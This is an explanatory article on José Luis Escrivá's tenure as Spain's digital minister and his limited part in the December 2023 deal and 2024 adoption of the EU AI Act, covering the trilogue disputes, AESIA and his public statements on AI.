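# José Luis Escrivá and the final agreement and adoption of the EU AI Act

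## Escrivá's office and the law he inherited

José Luis Escrivá Belmonte is a Spanish economist who served as Spain's minister for digital transformation from November 2023 to September 2024, a period that included the final agreement on the AI Act and its adoption. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems and models in the European Union according to the risk they pose. From July to December 2023, Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which the member states' governments make law, and negotiated on their behalf. Carme Artigas, secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the talks. A secretary of state ranks directly below a minister in Spain, so Escrivá was Artigas's superior, though he had held his post for only a few weeks when the Parliament and the Council reached their deal.

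### From central banking to the digital ministry

Escrivá was born in Albacete in 1960. According to the Banco de España's *José Luis Escrivá*, he joined the central bank in 1985, headed the European Central Bank's monetary policy division from 2000 to 2004, and then was chief economist of the bank BBVA until 2010. In 2014 he took charge of AIReF, the independent authority that checks whether Spanish governments follow their fiscal rules. The World Economic Forum's *José Luis Escrivá* describes him as its first president. He left in 2020 to become minister for inclusion, social security and migration, a post he held for almost four years.

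None of these was a technology post. When Escrivá presented his plans for the digital ministry to a parliamentary committee in January 2024, he recalled the broad support for a pension reform and for a guaranteed minimum income. He hoped for the same kind of consensus on AI, according to the transcript published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2024), the lower house of parliament.

His time at the digital ministry began on 20 November 2023, when King Felipe VI appointed him on the proposal of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. The appointment, with those of the other ministers, is in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 835/2023, de 20 de noviembre* (2023), a decree in the official gazette. On 29 December Sánchez added the civil service to the portfolio, and Escrivá became minister for digital transformation and the civil service. (Some official translations have "public function",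 a literal rendering of *función pública*.)

*Real Decreto 889/2024, de 5 de septiembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2024) ended Escrivá's term as minister on 5 September 2024, and *Real Decreto 891/2024, de 5 de septiembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2024) made him governor of the Bank of Spain the same day. He handed over the ministry to Óscar López on 6 September (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López recibe la cartera de Transformación Digital*, 2024). Any later ministry announcements about AI were made under López.

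### The minister and the negotiator

Before Escrivá, Nadia Calviño was responsible for AI policy as first vice-president and minister for economic affairs and digital transformation. She was still in charge, as acting minister, when Spain hosted an assembly of the European AI Alliance in Madrid in mid-November 2023. She opened the event with the European commissioner Thierry Breton. Artigas hosted it and chaired a closed session that ended with twelve countries signing a declaration on AI cooperation. The government's account, La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI between Europe, Latin America* (2023), is dated 17 November, three days before Escrivá's appointment. By then the presidency was already negotiating the AI Act with the Parliament and hoped to finish before the end of the year. Escrivá inherited that deadline, and Artigas stayed on under him.

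The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 829/2023, de 20 de noviembre* (2023) split Calviño's department. Calviño kept the economy, commerce and enterprise, while Escrivá's new ministry took telecommunications, digital transformation and the promotion of AI. At the time of the December deal, his ministry still had its original two secretariats of state, one for digitalisation and AI and one for telecommunications and digital infrastructure. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1230/2023, de 29 de diciembre* (2023) then added the secretariat of state for the civil service, which moved from the finance ministry. The move was part of a reshuffle that La Marea reported in *Carlos Cuerpo, hasta ahora secretario general del Tesoro, será el nuevo ministro* (2023), in which Carlos Cuerpo took over the economy ministry because Calviño was leaving to head the European Investment Bank.

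Escrivá told the Congreso de los Diputados that he knew of no other government that had put digital policy and the civil service under one minister. He thought the two would help each other, because AI tools could improve public services and public offices could try new tools in safe settings first, which might give citizens some confidence in them before businesses adopted them.

*Ley 50/1997, de 27 de noviembre, del Gobierno* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1997) sets out the basic division of work between ministers and secretaries of state. Ministers are members of the Government, sit in the Council of Ministers (the Spanish cabinet), and are responsible for everything in their department. Secretaries of state are not members of the Government, though the cabinet can call them to its meetings. Each is directly responsible for carrying out policy in one area, under the minister's direction.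 A minister can also delegate powers to them.

A later decree, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (2024), applies this to AI. Under it, the secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI represents Spain abroad on digital matters, together with the foreign ministry and under the minister's "superior direction". The decree came more than two months after the deal, so Artigas did not negotiate under it, but it matches the earlier division of work, in which the secretary of state negotiated and the minister answered for the result. Escrivá can therefore claim political responsibility for Spain's conduct from 20 November onwards, though this does not mean that he negotiated the articles himself.

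### How a presidency speaks for 27 governments

The way the EU makes laws is a second reason for caution about calling the AI Act anybody's personal achievement. For a law like this one, the European Commission proposes a text, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council settled on its version in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023.

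The Parliament and the Council reconcile their versions of a law in trilogues, which are informal, closed talks between their negotiators, with the Commission taking part. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), explains that the Parliament has written rules on how its own negotiators must work and keep their colleagues informed, while the number of meetings and how they are run depend on the law in question. Most of the work revolves around a four-column table. Usually the first three columns hold the Commission's proposal and the two rival versions, and the negotiators fill in the compromise in the fourth as they go.

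The presidency represents the Council of the EU in negotiations. The Council describes itself as made up of ministers from 27 governments. A talk for the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of public affairs professionals, explains how the Council works out what those governments will accept. Working groups of national officials first discuss the technical points and agree on what they can. Disputes go to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which brokers political compromises. Ministers then confirm the text, which others have often already negotiated.

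Coreper also gives the presidency its mandate, which limits the concessions it may make. If the Parliament insists on a ban that the mandate does not allow, the presidency cannot agree to it, even if its own government supports the ban. It has to ask the ambassadors for a wider mandate or offer the Parliament something different. Once the negotiators have a provisional deal, Coreper examines the whole package before the Council votes.

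Because of that vote, the presidency must negotiate on behalf of all the member governments. If Spain had conceded something that a large enough group of them needed, they could have blocked the deal. A position Artigas defended in a trilogue is therefore weak evidence of what Spain wanted, let alone of what Escrivá thought.

Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, writes that the presidency's formal role is only to chair meetings, but that member states have gradually given it powers to structure the agenda and broker agreements, which a government could use for its own ends. It could, for example, choose which dispute to tackle first, draft the compromise that everyone else then has to argue against, or push for a result before its six months run out, which for Spain meant by 31 December 2023.

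### The law on the table

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. In June 2024 Escrivá's ministry summarised the scheme as four levels of risk in a set of slides, La Moncloa's *AESIA*.

The top level covers uses that the Act bans outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The second level covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a long list of duties. The ministry's examples were software for hiring, promoting and evaluating employees, and software for assessing creditworthiness. The third level carries transparency duties. For instance, a company that runs a chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, is minimal risk, and the Act imposes few or no duties on it.

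General-purpose AI models do not fit neatly into these risk tiers, because a model that can write code, draft a letter and assess a CV has no single use by which to classify it. During the negotiation people mostly called these "foundation models". The Act has separate rules for them. According to La Moncloa, developers must document their data sources, evaluations and handling of copyright, and must supply documentation to the businesses that use the models. Developers of the most powerful models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, have further duties.

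Hiring software is an example of a high-risk system. Suppose a small company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The ministry's slides list the duties for such a system under seven headings.

The company starts with risk management, which means working out how the ranking could harm people and then reducing the danger. For example, a program that marks down gaps in a CV would put parents who took time off to look after children at a disadvantage. For data governance, the company has to examine its data for patterns of bias and deal with them. The program has probably been trained on past hiring decisions, and if the employers who made them preferred men, its rankings may well favour men too. The company must also write technical documentation so that an authority can check how the system works, and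 the system must keep records while it runs so that it's possible to find out months later why an applicant was ranked in a particular place.

Transparency means something slightly different here than it does for a chatbot, because the company has to tell the supermarket chain what the score measures and where it is unreliable. For human oversight, a recruiter must understand the ranking well enough to question it and must be free to set it aside. A recruiter who clicks "accept" on every list would not be exercising real oversight. The final heading, robustness and cybersecurity, covers problems such as applicants reaching the top of the ranking by hiding the right keywords in white text on a white page.

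The Act still allows the chain to use a machine to rank people, on conditions. Most of these conditions fall on the company that built the program, but the employer must follow the instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight.

The separate rules for models apply if the company built its hiring program on another developer's general-purpose model. That developer must then give the company documentation about the model, and the company remains responsible for the program. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model, while in Spain AESIA would supervise the program. Under the ministry's timetable, the duties for this kind of high-risk system were to start 24 months after the Act entered into force, but the EU postponed them in 2026.

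### AESIA, an agency older than its law

AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is a public body in A Coruña, in north-west Spain. In December 2021, the budget law for 2022 authorised the government to prepare the agency, and a law on start-ups provided for its creation a year later. The government chose A Coruña as the seat in December 2022, and the cabinet approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023.

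At that point there was no AI Act for AESIA to enforce. Agence Europe's *Spain's Council of Ministers gives go-ahead* (2023) reported that Spain was the first member state to set up such a body, and that only two trilogues had taken place, on 14 June and 18 July. The agency's statute, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), refers to the Act as a proposal and presents the agency as a way to prepare for the duties it would bring. Until those duties took effect, AESIA was to work through voluntary supervision and quality seals, and to promote test environments where companies could try out their systems. Its powers to inspect and punish would depend largely on the European law still under negotiation.

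Under the statute, the labour ministry and the labour inspectorate also keep their role in employment relations, so the supermarket chain with its ranking software could have to answer to them as well as to AESIA.

Escrivá was running social security when the finance and economy ministers proposed the decree and the agency went to Calviño's ministry. The agency later moved to Escrivá's ministry with the rest of AI policy, and he was the minister when it began work in June 2024. The statute automatically makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI the agency's president, which put Artigas at the head of the future supervisor while negotiations on its powers continued. Critics who later questioned the agency's independence used this arrangement as one of their arguments.

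## The December 2023 deal and its adoption in 2024

When Escrivá took office on 20 November 2023, the talks on the AI Act had broken down over foundation models, and the Parliament and the Council were also far apart on police use of AI. Spain had less than six weeks left in its presidency of the Council.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The presidency wanted to regulate foundation models in tiers, with basic duties for every model and stricter ones for high-impact models. According to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency proposed on 7 November that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of these duties. The Commission could act on a complaint or on its own initiative, and could demand access to a model. High-impact models would also have to undergo adversarial evaluations,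 in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave.

At a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators had seemed close to accepting the tiers. The talks collapsed on 10 November because larger member states wanted to withdraw the approach, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The main objectors were Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from their own AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist at Euractiv, reported that the three governments did not want to hold back France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that might one day challenge the American companies.

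On 18 November, two days before Escrivá's appointment, the three governments circulated a joint paper. Its main argument, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, was that the risks come from the uses of AI and not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate the uses and leave foundation models to a code of conduct. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, with the intended uses and the results of any bias studies. There would be no sanctions at first, and later sanctions would apply only to repeated breaches of the code.

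Under the joint paper, the small company that sells the hiring program from the previous section would have all the binding duties for a high-risk system, while the developer of the large model the program uses would follow a code. Bertuzzi reported that the Parliament found it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden on smaller companies. The small company would also find it hard to check its program for bias if the model's developer didn't tell it how the model works.

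Together, the three governments represented almost half of the EU's population, and under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the law.

At a technical meeting on 27 November, the presidency told the Parliament's team that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, although it had proposed binding tiers a few weeks earlier. The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only in addition to binding duties. They wanted every developer to give technical information to the companies building on its model. They also wanted rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models that posed systemic risks. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the meeting ended without progress on the issue. The Commission offered a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

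### The mandate of 1 December

The presidency needed a new mandate from the ambassadors in Coreper to continue negotiating, and it requested this in two parts. It sent them the part on law enforcement on 24 November. The part on foundation models, governance and sanctions was due to follow on 1 December, according to IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text* (2023).

The ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December, as reported in Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. France still opposed strict rules for the models, while other countries, including Germany and Italy, were more flexible. The presidency was confident it could bring all three back behind the Council's position, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

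On 5 December the EU's telecommunications ministers met in Brussels for the last time under the Spanish presidency. Two of Escrivá's secretaries of state, Artigas and María González Veracruz (responsible for telecommunications), co-chaired the meeting. The AI Act was only an information point under "any other business", so the ministers did not renegotiate it there. In a statement on the Council of the EU's page *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2023* (2023), Artigas promised "a careful use of the mandate we got". According to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023), she also called the mandate "sufficiently concrete but also broad" and conceded that some of the Council's positions were still far from the Parliament's.

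Three issues were unresolved on the eve of the talks: the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, law enforcement, and the models. Artigas's priority was to reach a political agreement and leave the technical details for the new year, according to Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023).

### Twenty-two hours, a recess and another day

The trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December and ran through the night until early the next afternoon, about 22 hours. In *22 hours not enough*, Baccini (2023) reported an agreement in principle on foundation models, but none on police use of AI. The negotiators started again at nine on Friday morning and finished shortly before midnight.

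Reports of the talks' total length differ slightly. Euractiv counted 36 hours, the commissioner Thierry Breton gave 37 in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), and The Diplomat in Spain reported 38. The first session lasted 22 hours and the second, on the Friday, about 15, for a total of about 37. All these figures exclude the break of about 20 hours between the sessions.

The rules agreed for foundation models were much closer to the presidency's original tiers than to the joint paper. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the material they used for training, in addition to the duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the Commission, protect the models against cyberattacks and report on energy efficiency.

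A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a rough measure because it depends on the computation used to train a model and not on what the model can do, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk or are part of a high-risk system.

France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes in place of rules. The deal included codes, but as a way for developers to comply with the rules. During the talks, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the compromise as close to the Commission's text. Agence Europe later reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed in the final deal. These descriptions are compatible, because the Commission's text had kept the binding tiers that the Parliament wanted.

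The negotiators settled the third open issue, high-risk classification, by agreeing on an exemption. A system in one of the sensitive areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if its supplier shows that it does not pose a significant risk. They also agreed on fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for using banned AI, with lower limits for other breaches and for small companies.

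### What the police may do

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their face or other bodily traits. When police do this in real time, a camera in a railway station might compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. The Parliament wanted a ban because the system has to scan everybody to find anyone on the list. Police can also search stored video for a face afterwards, which the law calls "post" identification.

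According to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*, the Council's opening position would have allowed real-time identification for investigating any offence with a sentence of at least five years and would not have counted border areas as public spaces.

By December the Council had narrowed its demands, though they were still broad. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published the text the Council put forward during the trilogue. That text would allow real-time identification to find certain victims, prevent serious threats, and locate suspects in about twenty listed types of crime, from terrorism and murder to arson and trafficking in cultural goods. A judge would have to authorise each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when the police could start without permission and ask for it within 48 hours. If the judge refused, they would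 have to stop and delete the results.

The Council wanted to allow software to use biometric data to sort people by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation when the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. A note in the draft gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples.

During the first session, the Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full, according to Baccini, but they didn't do so. The recess came after it was clear that a Spanish proposal on law enforcement had no majority in the Parliament, according to a Euractiv summary in apdc-direitoconsumo's *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers’ Rulebook reach political agreement* (2023). The proposal was probably the text that Henning published, or a version of it.

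The table compares the two sides' positions during the trilogue with the provisional deal.

| Use of AI | Parliament | Council's text | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public spaces by the police | Ban | Legal for finding victims, preventing serious threats and locating suspects in listed crimes | Legal for the same three kinds of purpose, under narrower conditions and with prior authorisation from a judge |
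| Identification from stored video | Only with a judge's authorisation | High-risk, with a duty to notify the authorities | Only in a targeted search for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Ban, except with the person's consent | Legal with a direct link to a crime or threat | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Near-complete ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban at work and in education |

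The Council did well in the deal. It gave up the use of AI to sort people by sensitive traits and accepted limits on searches of stored video, but it kept real-time identification, which the Parliament had most wanted to ban. It also won an exemption for military and defence uses, and an emergency procedure that lets the police use a high-risk tool before it has passed the usual conformity checks. The Parliament secured a longer list of bans than the Commission had proposed and a requirement to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

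Some of the wording was still unsettled when the negotiators announced the deal. The Parliament's and the Council's press releases of 9 December, which IEU Monitoring (2023) reproduced side by side, differ on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast who will commit a crime. The Parliament's release lists it as banned without qualification, while the Council's release says the ban covers only "some cases".

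The Council's text is weak evidence of what Spain itself wanted, because the presidency was negotiating for 27 governments. The evidence that Spain wanted a deal is somewhat better. Henning, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, wrote that Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in the Parliament, seemed to have supported the Council's demands at least for a while. She belongs to Sánchez's party, which Henning said was keen to present a successful compromise. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's chief negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands.

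### Escrivá's part in the talks

Artigas, rather than Escrivá, spoke for the Council when the talks ended. In the Council's press release, she said that "we managed to keep an extremely delicate balance" between encouraging innovation and respecting fundamental rights. She appeared at the midnight press conference with Benifei and his fellow negotiator Dragoș Tudorache. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) identifies her as the Council's negotiator.

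There is no evidence that Escrivá attended the talks. Agence Europe, Baccini and Henning all covered them without mentioning him. His own ministry, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, also leaves him out of *María González Veracruz and Carme Artigas co-chair the last Telecommunications Council* (2023), its account of the ministers' meeting on 5 December. It describes the two secretaries of state handing over to the Belgians on behalf of the new ministry. The same two appear in the official photographs in the Council of the EU's *Consejo de Transporte, Telecomunicaciones y Energía (Telecomunicaciones), 5 de diciembre de 2023* (2023).

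Another Spaniard, Carlos Romero Duplá, did take an active part in the trilogue, according to a report in The Diplomat in Spain on a later conference. He was the counsellor for digital transformation at Spain's permanent representation to the EU, which handles day-to-day dealings with the other governments in Brussels.

There is no known statement by Escrivá about the deal from the days around it. He may well have commented on social media or to a Spanish news agency, as a minister responsible for a success usually would. Such a comment would show that he welcomed the deal but would be weak evidence that he had shaped it.

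Escrivá could have had influence in private, for example by approving Artigas's position or telephoning the German digital minister. Any such influence would have come late, because the tiers, the plan for enforcing them and the dispute with France, Germany and Italy all date from before his appointment. The revision of the mandate and the final trilogue took place during his tenure, but Artigas and the diplomats did the known work on both.

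In a text on AI supervision, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) describes the Act as a pioneering law that gained momentum under the Spanish presidency, without linking it to a particular minister.

### From political deal to law

The negotiators had agreed on the main points, but lawyers and officials still had to turn them into a finished text. Belgium took over this work with the presidency on 1 January 2024, and Spain became one of 27 governments waiting for the final version. Around the same time, Artigas left the Spanish government, and Mayte Ledo succeeded her as secretary of state.

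Belgium presented that version to the governments on 24 January, to accept or reject as it stood. According to Bertuzzi, France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and looked for allies to help it win concessions or even reject the deal. It needed Germany, whose digital minister, Volker Wissing, also had objections. But his coalition partners did not share them, and on 30 January he announced that Germany would support the Act. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, where AI was a major subject, so it chose to avoid a quarrel.

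The French government was divided as well. The economy ministry was critical of the deal, while the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police. France finally supported the deal "with strict conditions", and on 2 February all 27 ambassadors in Coreper approved the text.

It is unclear how much France gained by holding out. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. The French economy ministry said, "We have been heard." But the text had few last-minute changes, and Bertuzzi wrote that its operative parts were already locked. France's gains mostly concerned how the EU would apply the rules, and the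 rules that Artigas had negotiated for the models survived.

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. Coreper cleared the final text on 15 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024), and the Council adopted it on 21 May under the Belgian presidency. It was an "A" item, meaning that the ministers adopted it without discussion because the ambassadors in Coreper had already agreed on it.

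Spain voted in favour. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reported a unanimous vote, and the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) support this. They record Hungary's votes against three energy laws at the same meeting, but no votes against the AI Act and no abstentions on it. They do not show who represented Spain, so there is no basis for saying that Escrivá cast the vote himself, which would have been a formality for an "A" item.

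France and Austria attached statements to the vote, and Spain did not. France asked for the law to be applied in a way that would help European innovation. Austria considered the exceptions for real-time identification too broad and thought the Act should have banned the police from identifying people in stored video.

Ten days later, at a forum in the United States, Escrivá presented the Act as an example of good practice, according to *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024) from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

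The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The bans were to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after a year, and most other rules after two years. The EU has since changed part of this timetable. Escrivá left the ministry on 5 September, before any of these rules applied.

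## What Escrivá said about innovation, rights and limits

Escrivá did not negotiate the AI Act, but in the first half of 2024 he explained several times in public what he wanted from AI and what limits he thought it should have. He gave his fullest account on 29 January, when he presented his plans to the Congress committee on the economy and digital transformation. The transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados records his own words. The evidence for his later appearances is weaker, consisting mostly of press reports, official notes with quotations selected by the government, and slides that his staff may have worded.

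### The speech of 29 January

Escrivá asked the parties for three broad agreements, and he put AI and its ethical use first, ahead of Spain's technological capacity and the reform of the public administration. He said AI had sped up enormously in less than a year and that Spain should use it to help the economy and improve public services. He added that it also carried risks, so some uses needed to be watched and some even banned.

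Escrivá argued that society had to decide which decisions machines could make and which belonged only to people. He said unions, employers, consumer associations and NGOs should all have a say, but Parliament should settle the matter. He wanted a wide agreement because AI would be present in Spain for many parliamentary terms.

His speech put Parliament at the centre of this, while his ministry's press note, *Escrivá propone tres grandes consensos* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024), gave most prominence to a forum where civil society would discuss the uses and limits of AI. Members of Parliament were invited to join the forum.

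In his opening speech, Escrivá gave no example of a use he would ban or a decision he would reserve for people. Under the Act, the hiring program described earlier may rank applicants as long as a recruiter can overrule it. His principle is consistent with that rule, but it would also be consistent with a complete ban on ranking people by machine, or with a weak rule that only requires a person to sign the result. In his defence, he was asking Parliament to set the limits, so he could hardly have set them himself beforehand.

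### Half a point of GDP

Escrivá's case for promoting AI was economic. He told the committee that he had been reviewing the new research on productivity and found it very solid because it used randomised controlled trials, in which researchers give a tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with the others. He also thought AI differed from earlier industrial revolutions because it would raise productivity in services, which make up a growing part of the economy. Later in the session, he said he had used AI to write some computer code, which he then had to adapt.

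Escrivá pointed to a slide showing the studies but did not go through them. The slide is in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Comparecencia de Líneas Generales* (2024). In a US National Bureau of Economic Research study of 5,179 customer service agents, a chat assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%. In a Harvard Business School study of 758 consultants, those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than the control group.

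The third study, from MIT, covered 444 professionals who used ChatGPT. The ministry summarised its results as a 37% increase in productivity and an 80% reduction in time. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a person who needs 80% less time for each task can do five times as many tasks in an hour.

The same slide includes the unsourced claim that AI could add five tenths of a point to GDP growth in five years. In its press note, the ministry quoted Escrivá as saying "up to" five tenths over the next five years, but the transcript of his opening speech does not include that sentence. He showed the committee the figure but probably did not say it aloud.

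The size of the claimed gain is also unclear. If AI makes GDP half a percent higher in total after five years, the gain is a modest €7 billion or so, based on Escrivá's statement to the committee that a €12.5 billion microchip programme was worth 0.9% of GDP. If AI instead adds half a point to growth every year, GDP would be about 2.5% higher after five years, or some €35 billion. The ministry's wording in the press note fits the smaller figure better.

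The three studies cannot settle this, because they measure how AI affects particular workers doing particular tasks. To estimate the effect on GDP, an economist would also have to know how much of Spain's work consists of such tasks and how many companies will use AI for them. At the time, only 4.6% of Spanish microenterprises used AI, according to another of the slides.

Escrivá also said that information and communication companies had created 300,000 jobs since the start of the pandemic, one in five of all new jobs in Spain. This is good evidence that the digital sector was growing, but little evidence about AI, which by his own account had taken off less than a year before.

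### Six lines of work

Escrivá proposed six lines of work on AI: supercomputing, data and text collections, talent, applications in industry, AI in the public sector, and what he called a humanist AI. The first five promote AI, and the last concerns ethics.

Escrivá started with supercomputing because he expected the countries with the most powerful computers to benefit most from AI. Spain had just launched MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, and he wanted companies as well as universities to have access to it.

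He wanted to collect more text in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, with help from institutions such as the Royal Spanish Academy and the National Library. In his reply to the committee, he said that existing models had learned mainly from the internet and sometimes had an Anglo-Saxon bias, so Spain should add layers of its own information to them. The plan was partly about fairness, so the count of five to one slightly understates his interest in the harms of AI.

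On talent, Spain had already put about €500 million into some 260 research projects, and Escrivá wanted the universities and research centres to work together more. For industry, he planned to extend Kit Digital, a subsidy of about €3 billion that helps small companies buy software, to AI tools and to companies with up to 250 employees. He also promoted Next Tech, a fund meant to raise up to €4 billion, mostly from private investors, for young technology companies. He said Europe lagged behind the United States partly because it had too little venture capital, and he did not mention regulation as a reason.

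Escrivá wanted AI to help civil servants do their jobs. People describe their problems in everyday language and officials tend to answer in administrative language, so an AI "copilot" could help an official understand what someone needs and direct that person to the right place. Hospitals could use anonymised patient records to improve diagnosis. He made all of this conditional on citizens accepting it.

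The line on humanist AI took up one paragraph of the transcript, in which Escrivá repeated that Spain had to agree on which uses to prohibit and which to treat as critical. The slide for this line also included plans for a test environment for public AI projects, including one to help public employees plan their careers and one to detect and prevent disease. Even the ethical part of the plan therefore included some promotion of AI. But Escrivá had opened the speech with the question of limits, before turning to the six lines.

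### "We already have a European regulation"

Escrivá mentioned the AI Act in the part of the speech about humanist AI. He said that Spain had led the European regulation during its presidency and that "we already have a European regulation". The quoted statement was imprecise, because neither the Parliament nor the Council had adopted the Act yet. His claim that Spain led is fair if it means that Spain chaired the Council's side of the negotiation.

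Later in the session he explained the Act's legal effect. It is a regulation, so it binds people and companies directly. Spain did not have to transpose it into Spanish law, as it would a directive, which sets goals and leaves each government to write its own law. He said the Act would still need secondary rules at European level and that national authorities would supervise the actual uses of AI. He added that Spain should define a position as a country within whatever margin this left.

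That margin is narrower than his speech suggested. He expected each country to have its own limits, and told the committee that the national task would mainly be to assess critical and high-risk uses. But the Act already draws much of the line between people and machines by listing the banned uses and the high-risk areas. Spain can't take a use off either list, and it has little freedom to add new restrictions on products that companies may sell across the EU.

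National governments still have some choices. The Act lets each country decide whether its police may use real-time identification at all, within the limits that the Parliament and the Council agreed. A government can also decide which tasks its own offices automate, and Escrivá had a direct say in that as minister for the civil service.

### The case for rules that help innovation

On 9 May 2024 Escrivá spoke at an AI conference held by AMETIC, the association of Spain's digital industry. In the speech, reported by the trade publication Newsbook, he connected the two halves of his argument more clearly than he had in January. He said that AI caused mixed feelings because automated decisions were replacing human ones, and that the sooner people could be rid of this uncertainty, the greater AI's impact would be. He concluded, "We must regulate, but without harming innovation."

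This is the strongest version of his position, because it makes rules a condition for the economic gains he had promised. A supermarket chain may put off buying hiring software if it doesn't know whether the software will be legal in two years. Applicants may object less to the software if they know a recruiter has to check it. In both cases, a clear rule could increase the use of AI, which the productivity gains depend on.

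The argument works only if the benefit of greater certainty outweighs the costs the rules add. The small company that makes the hiring program has to meet all the high-risk duties before it can sell anything, while a large competitor can spread the cost of the same work over many more customers. Escrivá gave no estimate of these costs. Greater certainty also does not help with every kind of harm, since a clear rule can still allow an unfair ranking.

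He also called for a worldwide social consensus on AI, which he said Europe had already achieved. The EU institutions had reached an agreement, but that does not show that the public agreed, and Escrivá himself was still asking for a Spanish consensus on the limits of AI.

### The AI strategy of May 2024

Escrivá announced at the AMETIC conference that the cabinet would approve a new AI strategy the following week, with €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025. El Cronista, using a report from the news agency EFE, compared this with the €500 million planned for an earlier strategy.

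The cabinet approved the 2024 AI strategy on 14 May. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's press note *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), the €1.5 billion was in addition to €600 million already mobilised, and most of it came from the recovery plan, which the EU largely finances. The strategy has eight parts, which the ministry called levers.

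| Lever | Main measures | Amount in the press note |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | Upgrade of MareNostrum 5, with 20% of its capacity for industry | €90 million |
| Data centres | New rules on location and sustainability | No figure |
| Language models | ALIA, a family of public models | No figure |
| Talent | Grants, vocational training and teacher training | €160 million |
| Public sector | A laboratory for pilot projects | No figure |
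| Private sector | Advice and software for small companies, finance for AI companies | €1,050 million |
| Cybersecurity | A future law | No figure |
| Transparent and ethical AI | AESIA as think tank, supervisor and international representative | No figure |

The amounts add up to €1.3 billion, about four fifths of it for the private sector. EU regional funds were to provide up to €300 million more for talent and the private sector. The strategy was mainly a plan to spread AI, as Escrivá's six lines had been. It gave no figure for ethical AI, but this does not prove that the government cared little about it, since a supervisor needs far less money than a subsidy programme.

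The ministry said that Spanish and the country's other official languages would make up more than 20% of the training data for ALIA's models, compared with less than 5% for existing models. At the press conference after the cabinet meeting, Escrivá justified a public model as a way to include enough of these languages and to document the training data openly. He did not intend it to replace commercial models, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024).

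He also said, in the government's unofficial translation, "Certain decisions must be taken by humans and not by machines," and urged Parliament to reach a consensus. This was firmer than his January speech, in which he had asked what the limits of AI should be. The government's summary does not list those decisions.

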